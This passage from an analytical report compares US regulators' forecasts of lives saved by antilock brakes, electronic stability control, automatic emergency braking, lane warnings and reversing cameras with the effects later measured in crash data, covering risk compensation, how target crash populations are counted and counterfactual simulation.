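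The behavioural evidence supports some risk compensation, but the crash result doesn't establish that it cancelled the whole benefit. A taxi fleet has too few crashes to distinguish no effect from a small reduction, and the much larger American data show a reduction of 4% to 8% in all car crashes. The trial correctly indicated that the brakes would change the types of crashes more than their number, which no stopping test could have shown. It was less informative about severity, perhaps because city taxis are less likely to run off a fast rural road. In the United States, the added crashes were often deadly.

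For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Saetermo filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport in Oslo and questioned the drivers when they arrived. They expected drivers to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for those that only reduce injuries. Taxis with antilock brakes did follow the vehicle ahead more closely than taxis without them. They found no difference in speed, but dense traffic may have kept drivers from going as fast as they wanted.

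The Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned to their cabs, so those with antilock brakes may have followed closely anyway. Taxis with the brakes also made fewer lane changes, and their drivers wore seat belts less often, but differences in the drivers or cars could explain both. In any case, closer following would lead mainly to collisions with the vehicle ahead, not to run-off-road crashes.

### The search for faster driving

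Higher speed is the behavioural change most likely to send cars off the road. Evans argued that antilock brakes must raise average speeds at least slightly, because some drivers sometimes go faster with them and nobody goes slower. His evidence for both premises was informal and came from conversations and audiences at his talks. He also found that the ratio of speeding convictions to other traffic convictions was 18% higher among Oregon owners of cars with the brakes than among owners of the previous year's models without them. The brakes may not explain this difference, because newer cars may attract faster drivers and some owners may have been driving a different car when the police stopped them. Evans considered the result only a reason for more research.

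Smiley and Rochford found a clearer effect on a closed course in 1991, when they tested 80 people, half of them with antilock brakes. Those who heard about the system's benefits and practised hard braking with it drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. Those who only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster. Few car buyers practise emergency stops, so the result may not apply to most ordinary driving.

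NHTSA therefore measured speeds on public roads. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) aimed laser speed guns and video cameras from bridges over four divided highways in Ohio. They used number plates to identify which of 7,464 passing vehicles had antilock brakes. Vehicles with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 mph and those without averaged 69.5 mph.

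The researchers reported no significant effect of antilock brakes on speed in their full statistical model, which also included the site, the road surface and the age of the vehicle. In a simple comparison of averages, however, vehicles with the brakes were faster by more than three standard errors, and they were faster at all four sites. Newer vehicles went faster and were more likely to have the brakes, so vehicle age is a plausible reason for the raw difference.

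Even if the brakes caused the whole 0.4 mph gap, speeds would have risen by only about 0.6%. The gap was nearly the same on wet and dry roads, although the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was much larger on slippery roads. But Mazzae and colleagues measured speeds only in daylight, mostly on straight stretches of highway. They could not rule out faster driving on rural bends, at night or among a small group of reckless drivers.

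NHTSA lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months. Each person drove for one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and half started with antilock brakes. The researchers told the drivers which brakes they had but described the project as a test of recording equipment. When commuting at 55 mph or more, the drivers averaged 65.1 mph with antilock brakes and 65.3 mph without. They also followed other vehicles slightly less closely with antilock brakes, but sensor failures limited this result to half the drivers. None of the differences was statistically significant.

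Drivers aged 18 to 25 went about 3 mph faster than those aged 40 to 60, so the method could detect a difference of that size. With 12 drivers, it could easily have missed a much smaller one. The drivers also had little chance to learn what the brakes could do. The equipment recorded only 17 antilock activations in the whole study, many of them on bumps or rough surfaces. Of the activations with usable video, at most one happened in an emergency.

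Mazzae and colleagues concluded that antilock brakes do not lead average drivers to take observably more risks. The evidence makes a large general increase in speed unlikely, but the Munich and Oslo results suggest that some drivers respond in other ways. Burton, Delaney and colleagues (2004) reviewed the competing explanations in *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* and similarly thought that drivers' behaviour and inexperience probably contributed to the gap between track and traffic but were unlikely to account for all of it.

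Risk compensation alone, as Sam Peltzman described it, would also tend to increase deaths outside the car, but fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell. The steering explanation fits the pattern of crashes better, but NHTSA's experiments did not reproduce the effect. In 2009, 15 years after the agency first reported the increase in run-off-road crashes, Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no convincing explanation for it.

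### The deferred mandate

The test-track results almost led to a federal requirement. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for cars and light trucks, including antilock brakes, and in January 1994 the agency asked for evidence on their benefits. By then enough vehicles had the brakes for analysts to study real crashes. Those studies found no significant net benefit, and in July 1996 NHTSA deferred a requirement indefinitely. European manufacturers, however, promised to fit the brakes to all new vehicles in 2003 as part of an effort to protect pedestrians, according to Burton and colleagues.

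The case for antilock brakes had improved by 2009, although it no longer depended on saving lives. Kahane and Dang estimated that a 7% reduction in crashes causing no more than minor injuries would be worth about $9.3 billion for one year's crashes, in 2006 dollars and before discounting. They expected nearly all new American cars to have the brakes soon in any case, because NHTSA had decided to require electronic stability control, which builds on them.

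## Electronic stability control and forecasts from cars already sold

Electronic stability control depends less on the driver than antilock brakes do, because it activates when the car starts to slide, whether or not the driver is braking.

NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis, FMVSS No. 126, Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) explains how electronic stability control works. Sensors measure the car's speed, sideways acceleration, steering wheel angle and rate of rotation. A computer calculates how fast the car should be rotating to follow the path the driver is steering, and if the actual rate differs, it brakes one wheel to turn the car back. In a left-hand bend, it brakes the right front wheel if the rear slides outwards and the car turns too sharply, or the left rear wheel if the front slides and the car runs wide. Most systems also reduce engine power.

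A professional driver can often correct a skid by briefly steering the other way, but few ordinary drivers manage this in a panic. With stability control, they only have to steer where they want to go. The system cannot increase the grip available from the road, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. It also does not help a driver who falls asleep.

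### Crash records as a forecast

When NHTSA proposed to require electronic stability control in September 2006, manufacturers were already fitting it to about 29% of new cars and light trucks (including pickups, SUVs and vans). Analysts could therefore study real crashes of vehicles already on the road. The forecast in effect took the benefit estimated from crashes of the first models with the system and applied it to all the others.

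Unlike the 1984 air-bag forecast, this one could reflect harm done by the device itself, because the crash records of equipped vehicles include any crashes that the system causes, whether directly or by leading drivers to take more risks. Stability control also doesn't rely on catching other drivers' attention, so it could not lose effectiveness as they got used to it, which seems to have happened with the third brake light.

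In its first study, in 2004, NHTSA estimated that electronic stability control prevented about 30% of fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 63% for SUVs. An extended version of the study, which supplied the figures for the rule, compared fatal crashes from 1997 to 2004 in models made just before and just after the system became standard equipment. The control group was collisions on dry roads in which the driver was not at fault, such as being hit from behind. NHTSA estimated that the system reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 35% for cars and 67% for light trucks, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

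The agency also had results from a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. In the first experiment, 120 volunteers each faced a car entering from the side, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. They lost control in 6 of 180 cases with stability control and 50 of 180 without it, a reduction of 88%. In a second experiment, on a simulated wet road, volunteers lost control in 2% of cases with stability control and 38% without it, but the number of crashes did not differ significantly. Applying the 88% directly to fatal single-vehicle crashes would have greatly overestimated the benefit, because many drivers leave the road for reasons other than a skid.

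### The forecast of lives saved

NHTSA counted 27,680 deaths in 2005 in crashes that the system might have prevented. Of these, 15,197 were in single-vehicle crashes (7,717 in cars and 7,480 in light trucks). The other 12,483 were in collisions between vehicles, including 4,995 deaths in collisions where a light truck was the striking or at-fault vehicle.

The low forecast assumed that light trucks would benefit no more than cars and that the system would prevent no collisions between vehicles. The high forecast used the measured 67% for light trucks and added a 38% reduction in the collisions they caused:

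low = 0.35 × 15,197 = 5,319

high = (0.35 × 7,717) + (0.67 × 7,480) + (0.38 × 4,995) = 9,611

These figures are the lives saved each year if every vehicle has the system, compared with none having it. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis, Proposed FMVSS No. 126, Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006) gave a similar range of 5,252 to 10,292.

The forecast for the rule itself was much smaller, at 1,547 to 2,534 lives saved a year. Manufacturers' plans implied that 71% of new vehicles would have the system by the 2011 model year without the rule, so NHTSA credited the rule only with the rest. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the net cost was below $450,000 for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented. NHTSA valued preventing a death at $3.75 million, so its uncertainty about light trucks did not affect the decision.

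Nobody can observe what manufacturers would have done without the rule, and their plans for cars were a poor guide at first. They had planned to fit the system to 36% of cars in the 2008 model year, but the actual share was 25%, according to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012). For 2010, the plan was 52% of cars and the actual share was 76%. The rule required each large manufacturer to fit the system to 75% of its vehicles that year, less any credits for earlier production. The rule probably sped up the change, although some manufacturers were already revising their plans. Ford, for example, announced five days before the rule was proposed that all its cars and light trucks would have the system by 2010.

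### Effectiveness with more data

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, repeated the comparison using fatal crashes up to 2011. He used 59 car models and 54 light-truck models, with up to three model years before and after the change. His main estimates were reductions of 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks in fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those in which the first harmful event was a collision with an animal, pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside the vehicle.

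| Type of fatal crash | Vehicles | Estimate behind the 2007 forecast | 2014 estimate | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, as defined above | Cars | 35% | 37.8% | 1.08 |
| Single-vehicle, as defined above | Light trucks | 67% | 55.9% | 0.83 |
| First-event rollovers | Cars | 69% | 59.5% | 0.86 |
| First-event rollovers | Light trucks | 88% | 74.0% | 0.84 |
| Collisions between vehicles, driver at fault | Cars | 19% (not significant) | 16.1% | 0.85 |
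| Collisions between vehicles, driver at fault | Light trucks | 38% | 16.1% | 0.42 |

The single-vehicle estimates agreed well with later results. For light trucks, the original estimate had a 90% range of 55% to 78%, which just includes the later figure of 55.9%. NHTSA's low forecast assumed 35% for light trucks, so the later result fell between the agency's two assumptions.

The rollover figures are less comparable. Kahane's "first-event" rollovers include those in which the vehicle first hit something that tripped it, such as a kerb or a ditch. He also left out models that gained rollover curtains (air bags that cover the side windows) at the same time as stability control, because his estimate for stability control might otherwise have included lives the curtains saved.

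NHTSA's July 2007 report on its extended study gives another pair of early figures, a 36% reduction in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars and a 70% reduction for light trucks. This category is narrower than all single-vehicle crashes because it omits those that happen on the road itself. Kahane compares the 36% with 31.3%, his result for cars in single-vehicle crashes other than first-event rollovers. If rollovers should be included, his 37.8% is the closer match. The forecast ratio is therefore 0.87 or 1.05 for cars and 0.65 or 0.80 for light trucks.

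The estimates for collisions between vehicles were the weakest part of the forecast. NHTSA treated any effect that was not statistically significant as zero, so it counted no lives saved in collisions that car drivers caused, although its best estimate was a 19% reduction. With more data, Kahane found a significant reduction of 16.1%. NHTSA's estimate of a 38% reduction for light trucks was significant from the start but was more than double the later estimate.

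These two errors nearly cancelled out in the high forecast. Applying Kahane's percentages to the 2005 deaths gives about 2,000 lives saved in collisions between vehicles, compared with about 1,900 in the high forecast and none in the low one. Adding single-vehicle crashes brings the total to about 9,100 lives saved a year, near the top of NHTSA's range of 5,319 to 9,611.

### Early buyers and luxury models

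Selective recruitment was a smaller problem in NHTSA's study than in most studies of optional equipment. NHTSA excluded models with optional stability control because it could not tell which vehicles had it, so everyone who bought one of the later vehicles in the study got the system whether or not they wanted it. Some cautious people may have chosen a model because it had stability control, but the study still compared buyers of the same model a few years apart.

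It was less clear whether the results would apply to other vehicles. The cars in the early sample were mainly Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors luxury models, and the SUVs were from Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and Lexus. The light-truck sample also included a few 15-passenger vans but was not representative of pickups and minivans. Most new vehicles, including cheaper cars and pickups, did not offer electronic stability control until the 2010 model year.

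For cars, sampling luxury models seems to have distorted the estimate little, since it rose only from 35% to 37.8% when ordinary models were added. But some of the early cars, made by General Motors, had a version that could brake only the two front wheels, while the rule required one that could brake all four. NHTSA compared run-off-road crashes of all severities in six states and found reductions of 33% with the two-wheel version and 48% with the four-wheel version. The two-wheel version would have lowered the early estimate, which could have hidden some overestimation caused by sampling luxury models.

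For light trucks, the estimate fell from 67% to 55.9%. NHTSA had warned that SUVs might benefit more than pickups and minivans, in which case a sample with more pickups and minivans would show a smaller effect. The early sample was also small, so the fall could be due to chance. Kahane did not publish separate results for SUVs and pickups, so we can't tell from his figures which explanation is right.

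### A fair comparison for 2015

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in 2015. Dividing this by the 2007 forecast gives a ratio of 0.20 to 0.37, which is misleading because the forecast was for a fleet in which every vehicle had the system and for a year with many more deaths to prevent. The high end of the forecast also included collisions between vehicles, which the 2015 figure leaves out.

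As with seat belts, the agency works back from the number of people who died in vehicles with the system. If *F* people died and effectiveness is *E*, then:

lives saved = *F* × *E* ÷ (1 − *E*)

In 2015 there were 1,411 such deaths in cars and 861 in light trucks. With Kahane's percentages, the formula gives 857 lives saved in cars and 1,091 in light trucks, for a total of 1,949 when added before rounding. The calculation covers only vehicles that had the system as standard equipment. Another 1,351 people died in models on which it was optional, and some of those vehicles must have had it.

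The 2,272 deaths in vehicles with standard stability control were 23.2% of all deaths in this type of crash, which implies a total of about 9,800. Adding the 1,949 people saved gives roughly 11,700 deaths that would have occurred without those systems, 23% fewer than the 15,197 in the 2007 forecast. Vehicles with standard stability control would have accounted for 4,221 of these deaths, or 36%. That is the appropriate equipped share, because the 23.2% excludes the deaths that stability control prevented and is therefore too low.

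| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 forecast with the system in every vehicle | 5,319 | 9,611 |
| Single-vehicle crashes only | 5,319 | 7,713 |
| Adjusted for fewer potential deaths in 2015 (× 0.77) | 4,110 | 5,960 |
| Adjusted for the equipped share (× 0.36) | 1,480 | 2,140 |

The estimate of 1,949 lies inside the adjusted range, and the forecast ratio is between 0.91 and 1.32. Vehicles with optional systems make the size of each adjustment uncertain, but they don't add uncertainty to the combined result. If optional systems prevented more deaths than this calculation allows, the number of potential deaths rises and the equipped share falls by the same proportion, so the two changes cancel.

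About 46.5% of registered vehicles had been built with the system by 2014. Using that share instead would give a less favourable result, raising the adjusted forecast to between 1,910 and 2,770 lives and lowering the ratio to between 0.70 and 1.02. But the share includes vehicles that owners had since scrapped, and it doesn't account for how often each group of vehicles crashes.

The adjusted comparison does not independently confirm the forecast. NHTSA calculated the 1,949 figure from the 2014 effectiveness estimates, so the result mostly repeats the comparison of percentages. Both calculations also assume that preventing a given share of fatal crashes prevents the same share of deaths.

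### Estimates that kept changing

NHTSA first estimated that electronic stability control saved 863 lives in 2010, using effectiveness figures of 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks from a 2011 evaluation. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2010–2014* (2016) used Kahane's percentages instead and lowered the estimate to 682.

| Lives saved in 2010 | Cars | Light trucks | Total |
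|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 publication | 497 | 366 | 863 |
| Same deaths with the 2014 effectiveness estimates | 247 | 464 | 711 |
| 2016 publication | 236 | 446 | 682 |

The middle row applies the newer percentages to the 773 deaths NHTSA originally counted. Revised effectiveness accounts for most of the fall, and the last 29 lives reflect a lower count of deaths in equipped vehicles after the agency updated its list of models with the system. The formula also magnifies changes in effectiveness, giving 1.22 lives saved for each death in an equipped car at 55% effectiveness but only 0.61 at 37.8%.

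Smaller revisions came from updates to the crash data. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011) estimated that the technology saved 684 lives in 2009. The agency raised the estimate to 705 a year later, when it had the final crash file.

The 2011 evaluation had also found that stability control reduced cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects by 47%, slightly more than the 45% for light trucks. Kahane considered the figure for cars implausibly high and attributed it to a lack of data. The 2007 forecast had ratios of 1.57 for cars and 0.75 for light trucks when judged by the 2011 figures, and 1.08 and 0.83 when judged by the figures from three years later.

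Estimates published since then have not settled the question, partly because they measure different things. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* announces research that extends to 2019, but its figure of about 40,000 deaths prevented that year covers all vehicle safety standards together. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, studied police-reported crashes of all severities, but only from 2013 to 2015. After adjusting for travel speed and vehicle type, she found the system reduced the risk of a first-event rollover by 47.7%.

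That is well below the reductions of 71% for cars and 84% for light trucks that NHTSA used in 2007 for rollovers of all severities. The ratio would be about 0.67 for cars and 0.57 for light trucks. Webb cautions against direct comparison with earlier estimates because the methods differ. Her data contain only vehicles that crashed. Stability control also prevents other kinds of crash, and if these include some that she compares rollovers with, her method will understate its effect on rollovers. Her estimate for fatal crashes alone was higher, but not significantly so.

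## Reversing cameras, lane warnings and automatic braking

NHTSA based its forecast for electronic stability control on the crash records of cars that already had it. Most forecasts for reversing cameras, lane warnings and automatic braking were made too early to use such records, so analysts counted the crashes that each system might prevent, then estimated what share it would prevent. The first step, defining the target population, caused at least as much disagreement as the second. Published US counts for lane warnings range from 179,000 to 1,395,000 crashes a year.

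### Counting the relevant crashes

The simplest approach is to count every crash of a general type. Wang (2019), in *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, did this for NHTSA, using police-reported crashes from 2011 to 2015. Wang deliberately disregarded differences in sensors and operating speeds, so the counts apply to any version of a technology.

| Type of crash | Crashes a year | Share of all crashes | Deaths a year | Share of all deaths |
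|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 1,703,541 | 29.4% | 1,275 | 3.8% |
| Lane departure | 1,126,397 | 19.4% | 14,844 | 44.3% |
| Front of vehicle hits pedestrian or cyclist | 111,641 | 1.9% | 4,106 | 12.3% |
| Reversing | 148,533 | 2.6% | 74 | 0.2% |

An automatic brake that only recognises other vehicles could therefore prevent many crashes but few deaths, while a lane system could prevent far more deaths if it works.

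Other analysts removed crashes that a real system could not have affected. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Potential Reductions in Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths from Large-Scale Deployment* compares two counts for lane warnings, both by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In 2008 Farmer counted 483,000 relevant crashes a year, including 10,345 fatal ones. In 2011 Jermakian allowed for the known limits of the systems then on sale and reduced the count to 179,000, including 7,529 fatal crashes.

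The AAA Foundation, founded by an American motoring organisation, made its own count for 2016 and published each step. It started with every crash in which a car or light truck unintentionally left its lane.

| Step | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unintentional lane departures | 1,395,000 | 589,000 | 15,445 |
| Rain, snow or fog, which can block the camera's view | −295,000 | −108,000 | −1,717 |
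| Snow, mud or water on the road, which can hide the markings | −135,000 | −51,000 | −1,096 |
| Skids, equipment failures and swerves to avoid something else | −242,000 | −129,000 | −4,215 |
| Driver asleep, ill, drunk or drugged | −203,000 | −114,000 | −3,763 |
| Potentially preventable | 519,000 | 187,000 | 4,654 |

Only 37% of the crashes and 30% of the deaths remain. (The crash figures differ by a thousand because of rounding.) A forecast that applied a realistic effectiveness percentage to the first row would overstate the lives saved more than threefold.

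The last removal makes sense for a warning, because a sleeping or drunk driver may not respond. It is debatable for systems that steer the car back into its lane, which can act without the driver, but the AAA Foundation used the same count for both. Including those crashes for steering systems would raise the total to 722,000 crashes and 8,417 deaths, an 81% increase in deaths. Some of these drivers would presumably drift out of the lane again a few seconds later, so the right number for a steering system is probably between the two totals.

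Jermakian and the AAA Foundation both tried to allow for real limitations. Jermakian counted about a third as many crashes as the Foundation, but her 7,529 fatal crashes exceed its 4,654 deaths. Their use of different years cannot explain why she counted fewer crashes overall but more fatal ones. The difference must come largely from the analysts' choices about which crashes to include.

The range of things a sensor can recognise matters just as much for automatic braking. Jermakian counted 1.2 million crashes a year that a system able to detect other vehicles might prevent or make less severe, but only 879 of them were fatal. If the system could also detect objects, pedestrians and cyclists, it would be relevant to another 3,868 fatal crashes, making the total more than five times as high.

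These counts are upper limits. Jermakian assumed that every vehicle had the system and that it worked perfectly, and the AAA Foundation says it did not try to estimate the actual reduction.

### Replaying crashes with the system added

Counterfactual simulation is one way to estimate how many of the relevant crashes a system would prevent. In 2009, NHTSA completed four modelling projects with teams led by car makers, rather than wait years for crash data. Developers of driverless cars now use similar methods.

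In *Potential benefits of forward collision avoidance technology* (2012), Anderson, Doecke and colleagues at the University of Adelaide simulated systems that detect an obstacle ahead and brake. They started with 104 crashes that investigators had examined at the scene, 21 of them fatal. Software used the investigators' reconstructions to plot the position of the other vehicle or pedestrian relative to the front of the car at each moment before impact.

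The next step was to add a sensor. The researchers specified the shape, range and width of the area it could scan, and how long it needed to observe an object before predicting where the object would go. The more advanced version used the object's current position *x*₀, speed *v* and acceleration *a* to predict its position *t* seconds later, both along and across the road:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *vt* + ½*at*²

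A simpler version ignored acceleration and sideways movement, so it would not predict a collision with a pedestrian walking towards the car's path until the pedestrian was already in it.

The researchers then added automatic braking, specifying how long before the predicted impact it would start and how hard the car would brake. Braking earlier gives the car more time to slow down, but it also makes the system more likely to brake for something the car would never have hit.

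A simulation also needs an assumption about the driver. For automatic braking, analysts can keep the driver's original actions and add the system's braking to them. A warning has no effect until the driver responds, so the result depends on an assumed reaction time. In an invented example, a driver travelling at 60 km/h has not noticed a stationary car ahead. Braking slows the moving car by 8 metres per second every second.

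| System | Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No braking | 60 km/h |
| Automatic brake | 15 m | 22 km/h |
| Automatic brake that acts 0.3 seconds earlier | 20 m | No crash |
| Warning at 30 m, driver reacts in 1.0 second | 13 m | 29 km/h |
| Warning at 30 m, driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | 5 m | 51 km/h |
| Warning at 30 m, driver ignores it | No braking | 60 km/h |

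If a driver reacts half a second later, a useful warning can become nearly useless. Reaction times in ordinary traffic vary by at least that much, and forecasters have to assume a distribution of them without knowing how drivers will respond to an unfamiliar beep.

The last step converts impact speed into harm. Risk curves derived from past crashes give the probability of injury or death at each speed. If automatic braking cut the impact speed from 60 km/h to 22 km/h, and the risk of injury from 50% to 10%, Anderson and colleagues would count it as preventing 80% of an injury crash. They averaged these reductions for each type of crash, then weighted the averages by how common each type was in New South Wales.

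They tested 11 versions of the system. The table gives five, with reductions as a share of all fatal or injury crashes.

| Simulated system | Reduction in fatal crashes | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range sensor | 23% | 36% |
| Long-range sensor, brakes later | 21% | 30% |
| Short-range sensor | 24% | 30% |
| Short-range sensor, brakes later | 21% | 23% |
| Long-range and short-range sensors combined | 39% | 48% |

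The headline forecast was that such systems might prevent 20% to 40% of fatal crashes and 30% to 50% of injury crashes. The 23% in the fourth row is below the range for injury crashes, so the forecast was slightly too high for the weakest systems.

Anderson and colleagues warned that their figures assume the system always works and would need to be lowered to reflect how reliable real systems are. The figures account for objects blocking the sensor's view but not for darkness or other poor visibility. If a system worked 80% of the time it was needed, the forecast reduction in injury crashes would fall from 30–50% to 24–40%. The sample also included few crashes of some types. Only 11 of the 104 cases were rear-end collisions, the type for which there is now the most evidence from real roads.

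### Automatic brakes and collision warnings in traffic

In 2017 Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. According to the AAA Foundation, she estimated that crashes in which the car struck the one ahead fell by 27% with a collision warning alone, 43% with low-speed automatic braking alone, and 50% with both, nearly twice the reduction from the warning alone.

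The PARTS partnership found almost the same reduction, 49%. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that in newer models the reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries is nearly 60%.

PARTS also checked its method by using the recorded mileage of individual vehicles instead of control-group crashes. This gave an estimated reduction of 50%, compared with 48% from the usual method, so differences in mileage probably do not account for much of the apparent benefit. Other differences between the drivers could still contribute to it.

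The effect is slightly smaller for pickups. An Insurance Institute study of crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020 found that automatic braking lowered pickups' rear-end crash rates by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

Claims for damage to other people's property fell by much less than front-to-rear crashes did, but these claims cover every kind of crash, including many that a forward-facing sensor cannot prevent. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of the Insurance Institute, found that Subaru's combination of collision warning, automatic braking and other aids reduced them by 15%, while a Honda system that only gave warnings reduced them by 10%. If front-to-rear crashes led to 30% of these claims, halving those crashes would reduce the claims by 15%. The systems reduced claims for injuries to other people by more, 35% for Subaru's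 and 24% for Honda's.

Jermakian's upper limits can be compared with measured effects for two types of crash. She estimated that forward-collision systems were relevant to about 70% of rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck the vehicle ahead, and that blind-spot warnings, which alert a driver to a vehicle alongside, were relevant to about 24% of lane-change crashes.

| System | Upper limit | Measured reduction | Measured ÷ limit |
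|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only | 70% of rear-end crashes | 27% | 0.39 |
| Collision warning and automatic brake | 70% of rear-end crashes | 50% | 0.71 |
| Blind-spot warning | 24% of lane-change crashes | 14% | 0.58 |

As expected, none of the systems reached its limit, which assumed perfect performance. The automatic brake came closest. The last column would be a forecast ratio only if someone had presented the limit as a forecast. Readers of such counts can easily mistake the limit for a forecast and conclude that the warning alone failed, although it prevented more than a quarter of the relevant crashes.

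The evidence on automatic braking for pedestrians is less settled. NHTSA cites a 2022 estimate by the Insurance Institute that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. MITRE's *PARTS Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports only a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. The PARTS category is not limited to pedestrians, and the two studies covered different vehicles, but these differences may not fully explain the gap.

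These results allow a rough check of the Adelaide forecast. In the New South Wales data, about 23% of light vehicles' injury crashes were rear-end collisions and about 11% involved pedestrians. Preventing half of the rear-end crashes and 9% to 27% of the pedestrian crashes would reduce all injury crashes by 12% to 14%. The forecast was a reduction of 30% to 50%, so the forecast ratio is roughly 0.25 to 0.5.

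Most of that gap comes from the range of crashes the systems were assumed to address. Even preventing every rear-end and pedestrian crash would have reduced injury crashes by only 34%, so the upper part of the forecast depended on preventing other types, including crashes at junctions, head-on collisions and some impacts with trees and other fixed objects. The rough check assumes that today's brakes prevent none of these, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, the simulation's assumptions appear to have been reasonable for rear-end crashes but much too optimistic about how many other situations automatic brakes would handle.

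### Lane warnings and the off switch

Lane-departure warnings have achieved much less than automatic brakes. Cicchino estimated in 2017 that they reduced single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11%, and injury crashes of those types by 21%. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes the 11% as a reduction in all crashes, but by its own figures only about 7.5% of crashes in 2016 were of a kind that lane systems might prevent, so a reduction that large is impossible. The Highway Loss Data Institute, however, found no statistically significant effect of Mazda's lane warning on insurance claims for vehicle damage.

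One reason is that many drivers turn the warning off. Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute inspected cars brought to dealers for servicing. In their early work on Hondas, only about a third had the lane warning switched on, while almost all had the collision warning on. A later study of more makes, published in 2018, found lane systems on in 51% of cars and front crash prevention on in 93%.

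The difference is understandable, because some drivers drift over a line or change lane without signalling several times on every trip, and a lane warning sounds each time. Automatic braking rarely does anything a driver would notice.

The 11% is also an average over cars with the warning on and cars with it switched off. If half the cars in Cicchino's data had it on, and their drivers were otherwise like the rest, the warning would have reduced crashes by about 22% when it was on. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 22% from simulator tests, but hadn't allowed for drivers switching the warning off, would have a forecast ratio of 0.5. The two groups of drivers probably differ, though. Those who keep an irritating warning on may be more careful than those who don't, in which case the warning itself reduces crashes by less than 22%.

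The most favourable result for lane systems comes from Volvos in Sweden that had both a lane warning and a system that steers the car back into its lane. Sternlund and colleagues estimated in 2017 that these systems reduced the crashes they were designed to prevent by 53%. Those crashes were about 57% of all single-vehicle and head-on crashes that caused injuries, so the AAA Foundation notes that the reduction across all such crashes was 30%.

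The 53% and 11% figures cover different sets of crashes, so the difference between them doesn't show how much steering helps. The American 11% includes many crashes in conditions where no lane system would work, and is better compared with the Swedish 30%. The Swedish figures also come from one manufacturer's cars and apply only to crashes with injuries, for which Cicchino's estimate was 21%. The gap between 30% and 21% is too uncertain to attribute to steering.

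### Reversing cameras and the 2014 forecast

A reversing camera depends on the driver even more than a warning does, because it only helps someone who looks at the screen. NHTSA completed its rear visibility rule in 2014, and it covered all new cars and light trucks from May 2018. The agency estimated that reversing cars and light trucks killed about 210 people a year, many of them small children, and injured about 15,000. It forecast that cameras in every vehicle would prevent 58 to 69 of these deaths a year, or 28% to 33%. The forecast allowed for drivers who would not look at the screen or react in time.

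The 210 deaths are almost three times the 74 that Wang counted for reversing crashes, though Wang tried to make the count as broad as possible. Wang's count was lower because it came from databases of police-reported crashes on public roads, which leave out the driveways and car parks where cars often run over children. Applying NHTSA's effectiveness range to a count this small would have given a forecast of only 20 to 24 lives saved a year.

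Nobody has directly measured how many lives reversing cameras have saved, because deaths in reversing crashes are too rare and too poorly recorded. Two studies measured crashes and injuries instead. Cicchino found that cameras reduced police-reported reversing crashes by about 17%. Keall, Fildes and Newstead studied 3,172 injured pedestrians in New Zealand and four Australian states, and estimated in 2017 that the odds of a reversing injury were 41% lower for vehicles with a camera.

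The forecast was for people behind the car, so the 41% figure is a fairer comparison than the 17% figure, which covers police-reported reversing crashes, most of them between two vehicles. The 41% figure gives a forecast ratio of about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the 17% figure. The 95% range for the 41% figure runs from 12% to 61%, so the true effect could easily equal the forecast or be well below it. The result is also for injuries, and the effect on deaths may be larger or smaller. On this evidence, the 2014 forecast was reasonable and may have been cautious.

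Automatic braking also makes a large difference in reverse. In a later study, Cicchino found that General Motors vehicles with a camera, parking sensors and rear automatic braking had 78% fewer reversing crashes than those with none of the three.

### The US automatic-braking rule

American car makers began fitting automatic brakes widely before any rule required them. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would put them on nearly all new cars and light trucks. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last target, for heavy pickups and vans. The standard was low, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. Many current systems do far better.

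NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, issued in 2024, is much more demanding. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also apply automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, though they need not prevent the impact at the highest speeds.

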